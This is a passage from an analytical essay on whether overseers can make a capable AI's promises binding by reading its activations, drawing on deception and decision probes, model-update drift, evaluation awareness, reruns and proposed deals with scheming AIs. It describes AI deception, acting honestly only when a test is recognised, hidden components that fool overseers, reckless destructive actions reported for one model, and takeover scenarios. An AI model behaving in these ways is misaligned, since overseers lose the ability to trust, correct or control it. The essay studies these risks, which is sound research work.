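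Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. If its scores had followed bell curves, it should have caught about 71 percent of runs with false claims at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but it caught 18.9 percent. It caught 56.8 percent at a rate of 2 percent and all 37 of those runs at 5 percent. These figures count catches per run but false alarms per turn, and runs across the whole benchmark averaged about 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently in each turn, a rate of 1 percent per turn would flag about 15 percent of honest runs of that length, and the limit would be only 5 percent of the benefit. If the false alarms all fell in a few runs, the limit could be close to 18 percent.

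Zhang and colleagues fed Gemini's transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Their result shows how well one model's activations can reveal false claims in another's transcript. This is useful to an overseer, but it does not involve reading the state of the model that made the claims.

The most striking success is in *Rift* (2026), where two small models played a bluffing game in which they had to make the user believe something false, using lies they invented themselves. A measure of their activations was higher for every lie than for a truthful answer about the same fact, and telling the models to hide their deception did not make it harder to detect. But this success is also the smallest, since one model lied about 24 facts and the other about 11. The comparison also requires a truthful answer from the same model about the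 same fact, and an overseer who had that answer would have little need for the measure.

Developers have begun to inspect the internal states of their largest models before release. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which describes the models and their tests, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware of transgressing as it does so. The card for the earlier Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how Anthropic monitored activations at scale during training. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, these inspections found patterns related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

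Such findings help explain something a model has done. Turning them into trust rates would require knowing how often the same patterns occur when the model is doing nothing wrong, and how often it does something wrong when the patterns are absent.

### Decisions that form before the answer

A promise concerns a future act, so probes that forecast what a model will do are more relevant than probes that detect a lie in progress. Ashok and May's probe for declining made confident forecasts in 15 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and more than 90 percent of those forecasts were right. If it makes confident forecasts equally often and with equal accuracy for both kinds of agent, the cases without a forecast do not change the ratio of q0 to q1. An overseer who trusted a model only after a confident favourable forecast could therefore make promises binding even if keeping them used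 up as much as 89 percent of the benefit, though she would rarely trust any model. The probes did worse when the model wrote longer responses.

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tests whether it is possible to predict, before such a model replies, if it will refuse a harmful request. The written reasoning is a poor guide, since a model may note that a request is illegal and then fulfil it. For s1.1-7B, probes of the model's internal states scored between 69 and 74 on F1, which combines the share of refusals a predictor finds with the share of its predicted refusals that are correct. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the written reasoning, scored between 51 and 55. Seven computer science students also did worse than the probe on a smaller test, and those who had studied labelled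 examples did worse than those who had not. After 20 sentences of reasoning, a probe could predict a reply that was up to 50 sentences away.

An F1 score gives only a rough idea of the trust rates. In the test where the probe scored 69, about 27 percent of the replies were refusals. If 69 percent of the refusals got a favourable forecast, and 69 percent of favourable forecasts were correct, then q1 is 0.69 and q0 is about 0.11.

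Some decisions can be read from a model's internal states before its reasoning starts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would use a software tool to handle a request. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests, and in all four combinations a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. The decision read at that point agreed with the one read at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time, and the later reading almost perfectly matched what the model did.

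They also changed the activations to test whether this affected the model's behaviour. With reasoning switched on, pushing the activations towards or away from the direction associated with using a tool flipped between 11 and 79 percent of decisions at the strongest setting. Pushing in an unrelated direction flipped none. In one example, a model could only adjust the volume, and it correctly told the user that it could not play a song. After the push, it instead reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

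This experiment gives an overseer some evidence of sensitivity, which accuracy alone does not. The activations the probe reads help cause the decision, so the reading would probably differ if the model were inclined to act differently. Natarajan and colleagues' figures do not show whether deception probes have this sensitivity, since those probes may respond to the topic or style of a response.

*Why2Speak* (2026), however, found that a model's decision whether to act or abstain took shape late in its reasoning. A probe applied too early would then find no decision, while one applied at the end may only pick up what the model has just written.

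The table converts these results into limits. For Ashok and May and for Esakkiraja et al., it assumes the probe is equally accurate for both kinds of agent. For Zhang et al., it treats the false-alarm rate as if it applied to whole runs.

| Probe | What it detects or forecasts | q1 | q0 | Most expensive promise, as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one dataset | A deceptive response | 0.99 | 0.04 | 96% |
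| Ashok and May, when confident | Whether the model will decline | 0.90 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Chan and colleagues, one test | Whether the model will refuse a harmful request | 0.69 | 0.11 | 83% |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | The decision at the end of the reasoning, from before it starts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2% false alarms | A false claim | 0.98 | 0.43 | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1% false alarms | A false claim | 0.99 | 0.81 | 18% |

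The last two rows come from the same probe. Halving the false-alarm rate cuts the limit by about two thirds, because the probe then misses many more dishonest models.

### From a present state to a later act

The forecasts in these studies extend only to the end of a single reply. But a promise may concern something the model will do next month, after new instructions and many other conversations, and the copy that has to keep the promise may have no record of it.

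A deception probe has the same weakness as the driver who detects lies perfectly but cannot tell whether a sincere traveller will change his mind. Let s be the chance that a model which will in the end break its promise means to keep it when the overseer reads it. An accurate probe passes it in those cases, so the limit shrinks to

(1 − s)(1 − q0/q1)

where q1 and q0 are the rates at which the probe passes honest and deceptive statements. For the probe that passes 99 percent of honest responses and 5 percent of deceptive ones, the limit falls from 95 percent to 85 percent if s is 0.1, to 47 percent if s is 0.5, and to less than 10 percent if s is 0.9. Even a perfect probe could not exceed 1 − s. Nobody has measured s for an AI, and it probably depends on the promise. A model that promises to refuse a certain kind of request in its next reply has little time to change.

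Developers also change the model itself. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models for four tasks, such as detecting harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models and tested the old probes on the new versions. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample. When the update only reduced the precision of the model's weights, about 2 percent of probes lost 0.05 or more of their AUROC. When the update involved further training, 43 to 54 percent of probes lost that much, depending on the training method. Probes retrained on the new version recovered most of the loss, which shows that the information was usually still there. Duan could also repair old probes without new labels by matching the new model's activations to the old ones.

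A probe's threshold can become unreliable after a model update even when the probe's AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim set thresholds for probes that flag harmful prompts and kept them fixed across 16 public updates to the models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1 percent to 15 percent. No AUROC in their main comparisons moved by more than 0.006, so an overseer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the rise. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the problem in all nine cases in the first part of the study.

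If a deception probe drifted in this way and still passed 5 percent of deceptive responses, its limit would fall only from 95 to 94 percent, because an honest agent loses nothing when the overseer rejects it. An update that lowered all the scores would be worse, because more deceptive responses would pass. Shire and Kim found that the share of harmless prompts flagged had fallen by at least half in one of 18 cases.

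Recalibrating a probe after a model is updated can make it accurate again, but the update may also have changed how the model uses the information the probe detects. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on one version detected information about a text's authorship almost as well in the other, but the way the models used that information to answer had changed. So an overseer whose old probe still works cannot conclude that the model will still act as it used to.

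One result suggests that the difference in size between a model and a more capable successor need not stop a probe from working. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a model's activations by their similarity to its activations on a fixed set of reference texts, which makes different models comparable. On a set of exam questions, a probe transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one performed close to chance. The result does not concern deception, and a successor may have different dispositions from the model that made the promise, even if someone can read it well.

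### Labels and tests

A trustworthy q0 requires examples of the behavior the overseer fears. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not have such examples for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Much of the deception that researchers have produced in AI models could likewise be behavior that gets a result without the model having any idea of what anyone believes.

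One example is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it came to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Nobody can label the case without knowing which. Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a fictional role, but then the model may only be playing along. In other cases the prompt seems to change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

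*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed seven studies of strategic deception and judged the overall evidence for it "weakly plausible". No study earned the highest rating. The review notes that the difference between deceiving on instruction and deceiving because of goals acquired in training remains unresolved. Most of the probes above were trained on instructed deception.

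Labelling examples is less of a problem for promises than for deception in general, because an overseer can label them by whether the model kept its promise, without settling what it intended. Ashok and May labelled their examples this way. But the overseer also needs cases in which the model could have gained by breaking its promise, and if she sets them up herself, the model may detect that they are staged.

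There is some evidence that models could detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could distinguish tests from ordinary use in every model it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar signal in 35 open models, with an AUROC of up to 0.86. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) suggests that such probes may respond to the layout of a prompt. When ordinary requests were laid out like exam questions, a standard probe classified more than 94 percent of them as tests. The probe did learn to tell tests from ordinary use when its training examples separated layout from context.

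Even if a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, the model may not act on the difference. In three families of models, pushing the activations at a single layer along the direction that separated the two hardly changed behaviour. A model that did act on the difference would make both trust rates misleading, because it would behave honestly in the tests the overseer used to estimate them. Training a model against a detector can also weaken the detector, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found for probes that stayed fixed during training.

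### Optimism and doubt about interpretability

Probes are part of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for optimism about the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

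Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none, because current methods leave part of a model's computation unexplained. He still wanted to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, since he did not expect behavioural tests to be fully reliable either.

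Later results support parts of both views. Researchers have decoded some of a model's decisions before it writes anything, and Ashok and May found that probes work better on larger models. Both findings favor Amodei's view. But some probes detect one kind of deception and miss another, which favors Nanda's.

The disagreement matters less for promises than for deciding whether a powerful AI is safe. Nanda doubts that anyone can reach very high reliability, but a promise may not need it. A probe that flagged 1 percent of honest models and missed a fifth of dishonest ones would be alarming as the only protection against a catastrophe, but it could bind promises that require giving up as much as 80 percent of the benefit. Nanda's argument is more damaging if the miss rate, q0, is unknown. An overseer who has measured q0 only on models that deceived when told to does not know whether it is a fifth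 or nine tenths for a model that deceives without being told to.

### Rerunning copies

An overseer can also predict an AI's behavior by running copies of it in the situation the promise covers and watching what they do. She doesn't need labels or a theory of the AI's activations, because she observes the copies' behavior directly. A model's output is usually partly random, so she can also repeat the runs to estimate the probability that the model will keep its promise.

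Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, measured a reasoning model's consistency by running it ten times on each problem and recording how often it gave the same answer. They also removed parts of the problem and ran the model ten times on each version, to find out which parts the answer depended on. This takes a lot of computing power when each run produces thousands of tokens, so they trained a second model, which started as a copy of the first, to forecast these results from a single run. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power.

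Rerunning an AI can replace a forecast of what it will do, but it can also supply labels for training a forecaster. An overseer could have many copies make a promise, record their activations as they make it, place them in situations that tempt them to break it, and train a probe to predict from the activations what each copy does. This would directly address the gap between making a promise sincerely and keeping it, at least for acts that the overseer can stage.

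As with any predictor's record, a few successes prove little. More reruns are a cheap remedy for that, but they cannot show what the model would do in a situation that she has not staged. Suppose that a model would break its promise in reality but keeps it whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a given test with probability a. An overseer who trusts every model that passes will then trust this one with probability a. If she never rejects a model that would really keep its promise, the limit is

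1 − a

A model that recognises the test 70 percent of the time could be bound only to promises that require a sacrifice worth up to 30 percent of the benefit. With three tests that have unrelated giveaways, the chance of the model recognising all three would be about 34 percent, so the limit would rise to about 66 percent. Running the same test a thousand times would not help if the same detail gave it away each time.

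Reading internal states is most useful here because a probe may show whether the copies treat their situation as a test. If the copies keep their word only in runs where the probe's signal for this is strong, the overseer has reason to distrust the result. The reruns are better evidence if the copies keep their word just as often when the signal is weak, provided that the probe responds to more than the layout of the prompt.

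A probe can examine the model that makes a promise, but if the promise falls due much later, the reading may be out of date by then. Reruns can show how the same model would act later, if the overseer can reproduce the later situation closely enough. Neither method can examine a successor that hasn't been trained yet, so when developers replace the model, the overseer has to probe and rerun the new one before she can rely on the old one's promise.

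## Whether an AI would be bound by an overseer who reads it

Suppose an overseer has a capable AI on computers isolated from the outside world. She does not trust its aims, but she fears that a reckless company will soon release something worse, and this AI could prevent that. She offers to release it if it promises to leave half of the reachable universe to humanity. Nobody will be able to enforce the promise once the AI is powerful, so she will release it only if she can tell by examining it that it will keep the promise.

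Like the hitchhiker, the AI has to keep its promise only if the overseer releases it. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, giving up half of the universe makes the price share one half. The promise then binds if she is more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep it as one that would not, which with symmetric accuracy means being right more than two thirds of the time. The price share is lower for an AI that cares less about each additional galaxy. If it values resources by their square root, half of the universe is worth about 71 percent as much to it as the whole, so the price share is about 29 percent and she needs to be right more than about 59 percent of the time.

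Once the AI is free, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping everything, so it must also follow a policy-based theory or have acquired a lasting disposition to pay before the overseer examined it.

### Whether the release depends on this AI

Sceptics dispute some people's inference that an AI with a policy-based theory would treat humans well out of a general readiness to cooperate. They argue that such an AI leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only because the contents of box B depend on what it would choose. If somebody had filled box B without making a forecast, it would take both boxes. It would also defect against a player who cooperated with everyone, unless most of the others it expected to meet would punish it. Sceptics accept that a predictor who is right just over 50.05 percent of the time is accurate enough for Newcomb's prizes, provided that her response depends on what this particular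 agent would do.

An overseer's guess may lack this dependence. Suppose she looks over the AI's weights, partly understands them, and concludes that minds of this general type keep such bargains half the time. Releasing the AI would then give humanity a quarter of the universe on average, which may be better than she expects from the reckless company. But she would have reached the same conclusion about a traitor of the same general type, so q1 equals q0. She releases the traitor just as often, and it ends up with twice as much as an AI that keeps the bargain.

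Her estimate could still be correct if half of these AIs keep promises for reasons of their own. But an AI that pays only when it benefits from being the kind of AI that pays would have no reason to pay here, so her 50 percent has to consist entirely of AIs that would be honest even with someone who could not read them.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. A salesman who knows which cars work asks $8,000 for one. If the share of working cars were fixed, the buyer should accept whenever that share was above 80 percent. But a clever salesman first finds out whether she can tell the difference, and if she can't, he brings out the broken cars. The share of AIs that would keep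 a promise to an overseer may likewise depend on how well the overseer can read them.

Pressure to release the AI has the same effect as a poor reading. Let m be the chance that the decision really depends on what this AI would do, and suppose that otherwise the overseer's organisation releases it regardless. Then q1 is 1 and q0 is 1 − m, so the largest share of the universe that the AI has reason to promise and pay is

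1 − q0/q1 = m

If a competitor is close behind and the organisation would release the AI three times out of four whatever the overseer reported, then m is at most 0.25, and even a perfect reading could not bind the AI to hand over half. Sceptics expect something like this, and also expect a sufficiently clever AI to manipulate the people examining it, which would reduce m further.

An older, seemingly more hopeful argument seems to imply that humans could build a superintelligence they did not control and expect it to treat them well, but it requires people to simulate the superintelligence more accurately than they can. The argument concerns a series of games in which clever players can work out which rounds will stay private and the others cannot. If the clever players defected in private rounds, the others would foresee this and refuse to cooperate with them in any round, so clever players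 do better if they cooperate even in private. This assumes that the less clever players can simulate the clever ones correctly in every respect except the calculation of which rounds are private.

Comparing the situation to a prisoner's dilemma does not help either. In the standard game, neither prisoner can make his choice depend on the other's. Some decision theorists have proposed that players could do so by simulating each other or reasoning about each other's decisions, but the players may not have this ability.

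### Seeming legible

An AI is legible to an overseer if she can see from its internal states how it will later decide. If she releases only legible AIs that would later hand over part of the universe, an AI that wants to be free has a reason to become one. Sceptics argue that it has a stronger reason to merely look like one, because it would then keep the whole universe.

Faking wins the AI a larger prize but may succeed less often. Suppose the overseer releases an honest, legible AI 80 percent of the time and is fooled by a fake 30 percent of the time. Honesty then brings the AI 40 percent of the universe on average, and faking brings it 30 percent. Faking is the better policy only if it succeeds more than half as often as honesty, the same threshold as before. If the AI has to hand over only a single star system, faking gains it almost nothing extra, so even slightly better odds for honest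 AIs would make honesty worthwhile.

Fakes might succeed more often than that. An AI with any control over its own mind could add a small component that tests how well the other party understands it, perhaps by checking whether they can read a password stored there. The AI would keep its promises only to those who pass. An overseer who understood most of the mind, but not this component, would think the AI keeps its bargains. Another superintelligence would find the password and could trade with the AI safely. If Anyone Builds It compares such an AI to a salesman who is honest only when the customer is a mechanic.

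Other powerful agents might refuse to deal with an AI that cheats weaker parties. But this would change the AI's policy only if trading with them were worth more to it than the half of the universe it could take by cheating, and sceptics doubt that it would be.

The overseer could reject every AI that she does not fully understand. A low q1 alone would then not stop the promise from binding, but she would reject every large neural network, because she does not fully understand any of them. The AI could give her tools for analysing it, but she would have to know that it had not designed them to mislead her.

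Theorists have described a reader that cannot be fooled. In 2014, MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, published work on programs that play a one-off prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their source code and programming languages differ. As long as its proofs are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that would defect against it, so q0 is zero and a promise could bind whenever keeping it means giving up less than the full benefit. But an overseer has no comparable proofs about a neural network, and she would need them to cover the mind it later becomes.

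### What the AI can find out afterwards

After its release, the AI decides whether to pay. By then it may know far more about the overseer than she ever knew about it. It can study her records, and perhaps her brain, to work out whether she was looking at the part of its mind that determined its choice. If she was not, her decision to release it did not depend on whether it would pay.

This affects even an overseer who is accurate on average. Suppose m is 0.6, so she really reads the AI 60 percent of the time and otherwise releases it regardless. If the AI cannot tell which has happened, it should be a payer, since payers end up with half of the universe and traitors with 40 percent on average. But an AI that can tell afterwards does better by paying only when she really read it:

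0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

The overseer still releases the AI when she reads it correctly, because it will keep its commitment in those cases. Humanity's average share of the universe falls from 50 percent to 30 percent. A good average record is not enough to bind such an AI, and each correct reading binds it only in that case.

These difficulties might matter less to someone who hopes for less than half. A single star system is about 10^-24 of the resources in the reachable universe, so the AI should hand one over unless q1 exceeds q0 by less than one part in 10^24. It seems absurd that an examination could be so uninformative. Sceptics grant that people are probably more likely to approve a safe AI than a dangerous one, but reply that this compares different AIs. The AI asks whether the overseer would have refused to release this very AI if it had been going to keep the star system. Once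 it has seen from her examination that she missed the relevant part of its mind, it can be extremely confident that she would have released it anyway.

The table shows how low its estimate of m would have to fall before it had reason to refuse. The last column gives the number of coin tosses that would all come up heads with about the same probability.

| What the AI promises | Share of the reachable universe | Refuses if m is below | Equivalent run of heads |
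|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A millionth | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 20 |
| A trillionth | 10^-12 | 10^-12 | 40 |
| One star system | 10^-24 | 10^-24 | 80 |

Eighty coin tosses' worth of evidence is possible to obtain, and an undiscovered password would supply a good deal of it. But the AI's records might also be false or its reasoning mistaken, and it is hard to see how it could reduce those doubts to one part in 10^24. Investigating would also save the AI nothing if it took as many resources as a star system contains, unless the AI wanted to study humans for some other reason. The sceptical argument is therefore much stronger for half of the universe than for a star system. However, that is of little use to an overseer who can't make her decision depend on the AI's choice.

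The overseer might try to create the dependence with copies. She could promise that if humanity receives its half of the universe, it will run many copies of the AI in its present situation and reward those that hand over half with 1 percent of the universe. The AI would then be unsure whether it was the original. But if it refuses, it keeps the whole universe and humanity never runs the copies. If it hands over half, its aims receive at most 51 percent. To create a real dependence, the overseer would have to run the copies before she decides, as Neal's simulating predictor does, and release the AI only if they hand over half. Sceptics think a superintelligence would still recognise the real world when it got there, since no test could contain as much computing power.

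Sceptics say that threatening to make the copies suffer if the AI refuses would also fail against a policy-based AI, because giving in to threats encourages others to make them.

### Whether someone who can check the bargain needs it

Another sceptical argument is that an overseer who could verify the bargain could do better by looking for an AI that would treat humans well without one. To know that the AI would spend half of the universe well, she would have to find a commitment in its internal states that governs its whole mind and any successor it builds, and confirm that its notion of what humans want is correct.

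She could also keep the untrustworthy AI contained and ask it to design a safe AI that would spend 99.9 percent of the universe on what humans want and 0.1 percent on the first AI's aims. She would check the design before running it. If the first AI refused, she could store it and try another untrustworthy AI.

That scheme avoids the need for trust only because the AI delivers first. If she instead released the AI on a promise to hand over 99.9 percent, the promise would bind only if she were more than a thousand times as likely to release an AI that would keep it as one that would not. A stronger bargaining position lets her ask for more, but a promise to hand over more requires a more accurate reader. She also has to be able to tell how much the AI will hand over, because if she can tell only that it will hand over something, it has a reason to give the smallest amount that would satisfy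 her.

The inference from being able to check an AI to being able to build one seems weaker. People often recognise a trustworthy business partner without knowing how to make anyone trustworthy. Similarly, an overseer who could recognise trustworthy AIs might look for one among many AIs that she did not know how to design. She might also ask for something simpler than a good future, such as preventing anyone from building a superintelligence and otherwise leaving people alone. The AI would still have to interpret "leaving people alone", but recognising that it would sincerely try to do what she asked is plausibly easier than confirming that all its aims are good.

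### Finding an AI that is already honourable

A more optimistic proposal relies on this difference. The overseers look for an AI that keeps its promises even without an incentive, rather than giving an untrustworthy AI a reason to keep them. They approach it while it is only about as intelligent as a human, tell it the truth about its situation, and ask it to stop all attempts to build superhuman AI for 1,000 years, with as little disturbance to human life as possible. After that, it and its kind would leave with half of the universe. If it accepts, they give it access to the world and let it become more capable. If it declines, they let it live on for a time but eventually pause its world.

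The AI must never lie, at least to beings about as intelligent as itself, and it must be able to commit itself, meaning it can turn itself into an agent that will do a certain thing and can tell whether it has succeeded. Parfit's traveller lacks this second ability. When the overseers make their offer, the AI can truthfully accept or decline. It would rather have half of the universe than nothing, so it makes itself into an agent that will keep its side of the deal and then accepts. This reasoning does not depend on how well anyone can read the AI.

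The overseers still have to find such an AI. In the proposal, they would run simulated worlds in which intelligent creatures evolve and form societies without knowing that anyone is watching. The overseers would read what the creatures write to one another about promises, lies and cases like the hitchhiker's, and check whether the creatures keep their word.

In hitchhiker terms, the driver listens through a long-range microphone while the traveller talks to himself about what he would do if someone rescued him. She drives past unless his principles are clear and he seems to mean them. He thinks he is alone, so he has no reason to perform. This is a good answer to the worry about seeming legible. The creatures also have a practical reason to be honest, since they could not think and plan together if they lied about their intentions. Both points lose their force if the creatures suspect that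 someone outside is looking for an honourable creature, so the overseers would have to discard any society that suspected this.

Suitable creatures may be extremely rare. The proposal's lower estimate assumes that one planet in a hundred produces creatures with at least a human level of integrity, and that at least 100 humans, about one in 100 million, would keep such a promise to aliens. Multiplying these fractions gives one creature in ten billion.

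With equal stakes, an overseer facing this base rate needs a favourable reading to be about ten billion times as likely from an honourable AI as from a dishonest one. She can accept somewhat worse odds if doing nothing would be disastrous. Suppose that without the bargain, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving and keeping the whole universe, an average of 0.1 of the universe. With the bargain, an honourable AI would give humanity half the universe, and a dishonest one would give it nothing. The overseer should then make the offer if the AI is more than 20 percent likely to be honourable. For that, a favourable reading must still be 2.5 billion times as likely from an honourable AI, which is a quarter of the ratio she needs with equal stakes.

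With equal stakes, eleven independent tests would be enough if each were 90 percent accurate for both kinds of creature. About 31 percent of honourable creatures would pass them all, compared with one in 100 billion of the others. But the tests would not be independent, because a creature that can fool one of them can probably fool the rest. If one creature in a million were dishonest and able to hide it on every test, 10,000 frauds would pass for each honourable creature that did, even if every honourable creature passed.

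If the tests met this standard, and their results depended on each creature's disposition, they would be far more accurate than necessary to make the promise bind, since a ratio of two is enough for half of the universe. The standard is so high because the tests have to find a keeper among billions of creatures that never knew they could gain from being one.

The proposal treats making even one honourable AI, rather than testing for one, as the main difficulty. Overseers might learn which evolutionary pressures, upbringings and cultures produce honest creatures, and recreate those conditions. If they could raise the base rate to one in a hundred, a favourable reading would have to be only about a hundred times as likely from an honourable creature as from a dishonourable one to give even odds that the creature is honourable. Training an AI to write thoughtful essays about Parfit's hitchhiker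 would not raise the base rate, because the AI could learn to write them without becoming honourable.

### Promises to those who cannot check

The strongest objection to this proposal is that it may mistake a human habit for a general feature of intelligent minds. Human honour works among people who are similar to one another and have limited ability to calculate. A more capable mind would gain more by being honest only with those who can tell when it is lying. It might also speak sincerely among its own kind about keeping every promise, when neither it nor its listeners had seriously considered a promise to aliens. Its private writings would then be poor evidence of what it would do for humans.

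A defender of the proposal replies that agents benefit from offers made by people who cannot read them. An agent is more likely to get such offers if it is known for dealing honestly even with people who cannot read it, and if it doesn't want to lie about this, it has to actually be honest with them. The defender also points out that the AI makes its promise while it is still at a human level. It could later start lying to less intelligent beings in new dealings without breaking that promise.

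The reply about reputation seems incomplete, because an AI could be honest with its own community and deceive outsiders who cannot warn anyone. The second reply is better, but it faces the objection that a growing mind might reconsider its old promises. Suppose a person promised half of the universe to aliens who eat their own children. If he later understood much more about morality and what promises are for, he might reasonably break that promise. On this view, a person can remain loyal to friends and fellow humans because he cares about them, without being bound to honour every agreement he makes.

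The defender thinks a mind is less likely to abandon old promises than to deceive new and weaker partners. The AI also might not have to change much. A capable human who could run 100 times faster and copy himself might stop all AI development within about a year, and the promise could forbid further self-improvement until the work was done. The critic doubts that anyone could reliably stop an AI's development at a human level.

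An overseer can tolerate some risk that an AI will change its mind if the alternative is bad enough. With the stakes above, an overseer who was certain that an AI was honourable now should make the offer as long as the chance of its later breaking the promise was below 80 percent. Finding such an AI is harder, and even the defender could not name a human he was more than 90 percent confident would accept the task and complete it. He thinks he would be honest with the aliens himself, but is not sure he could promise them so much work.

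An honourable creature might also have doubts about this particular promise. The overseers created it and would eventually pause its world if it declined, and some otherwise honest people think it is acceptable to lie to those who hold power over their lives. Finding one honourable creature could also mean creating and ending many societies of beings whose lives matter morally.

*If Anyone Builds It* is pessimistic about honour in AI generally. Humans value promises partly because a good reputation helps people who deal with each other repeatedly. Evolution could not easily produce a mind that kept only the promises that would benefit it in the long run, so it produced a general dislike of cheating instead. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same dislike. Even humans often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists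 broke many treaties with Native Americans once those peoples could no longer resist, though they mostly kept some others.

According to the supplement, weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their agreements, but this will probably break down as they become superintelligent. The supplement compares this to adults not feeling obliged to keep promises they made at age four. That comparison assumes a complete change of mind, whereas the honourable-AI proposal relies on an agent that is already mature and tries to preserve its promise as it grows. Nobody has tested either view on a mind that has grown that much.

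A superintelligence might have other reasons for restraint. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) draws on economic ideas about competition between jurisdictions, a ruler's stake in the prosperity of what it rules, and trade on credit. In his model, an acquisitive superintelligence stops short of taking everything under conditions he considers surprisingly weak. If he is right, such an AI would leave humans something even if it had made no promise and no overseer could read it. However, it seems that the AI would have a stake in people's prosperity, or want credit from them, only if they remained useful to it. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that humans could not punish a superintelligence and that it would gain nothing by giving them a large share.

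### Deals with AIs that cannot yet take over

Other proposals avoid this problem by making deals with AIs while humans are still in control. The reasoning, as summarised in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, is that an AI that could try to seize power, but could not be sure of succeeding, might cooperate if it had that option. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model, which may have quite different aims, to replace it soon.

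Under such a deal, developers would pay a misaligned AI to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws, and stop sabotaging safety research. They would put money into a foundation that represented the AI's interests, which would hold most of it until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. By then, people might have tools to reconstruct the AI's motives from stored records. Redwood Research expects the deal to help keep the AI honest, since it gives the AI a stake in a future that humans control.

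This is not a hitchhiker's promise, because the AI acts first and the payment comes later. Even a CDT agent has reason to cooperate if cooperating makes payment sufficiently more likely. Suppose the AI expects to receive payment 60 percent of the time if it cooperates and 30 percent of the time if it secretly tries to take over and fails, because investigators may not notice. If the attempt would succeed with probability t, and the payment is worth a fraction P of what a successful takeover would bring, cooperation is better when

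0.6P > t + (1 − t) × 0.3P

P has to be more than about 3.3 percent if the chance of success is 1 percent, and more than about 30 percent if the chance is 10 percent. If the chance is above about 43 percent, even a payment worth as much as a successful takeover would not be enough. An AI that gains little from additional resources would accept much less, but for one that wants as much as it can get, deals may be both useful and affordable for only a short period.

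How much the developers need to trust the AI depends on what they want from it. If it reveals a security flaw or demonstrates that it can reason covertly, they can check almost immediately. Safety research is harder to check, because they may not know for years whether the AI did its best. A model that does AI research for them probably knows what they can verify, so they have little reason to hope it will overestimate their ability to check. A promise not to take over is the hardest to check, since the AI could reveal one way of escaping and hide another to use later.

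A model's behaviour may vary with the prompt, so a promise made in one conversation may not commit the model in others. This hardly matters when the deal is for evidence of misalignment, which one conversation can provide, but a promise not to take over has to hold in every conversation. If each of 1,000 independent conversations had a 99.9 percent chance of respecting the agreement, there would be only about a 37 percent chance that all of them did. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the agreement to later prompts or training the model on documents about it, but says it is unclear how well this would work. Some models might also agree to a deal for no particular reason, even though they were not scheming and could not deliver anything, so Redwood proposes paying only AIs that really were scheming and could help.

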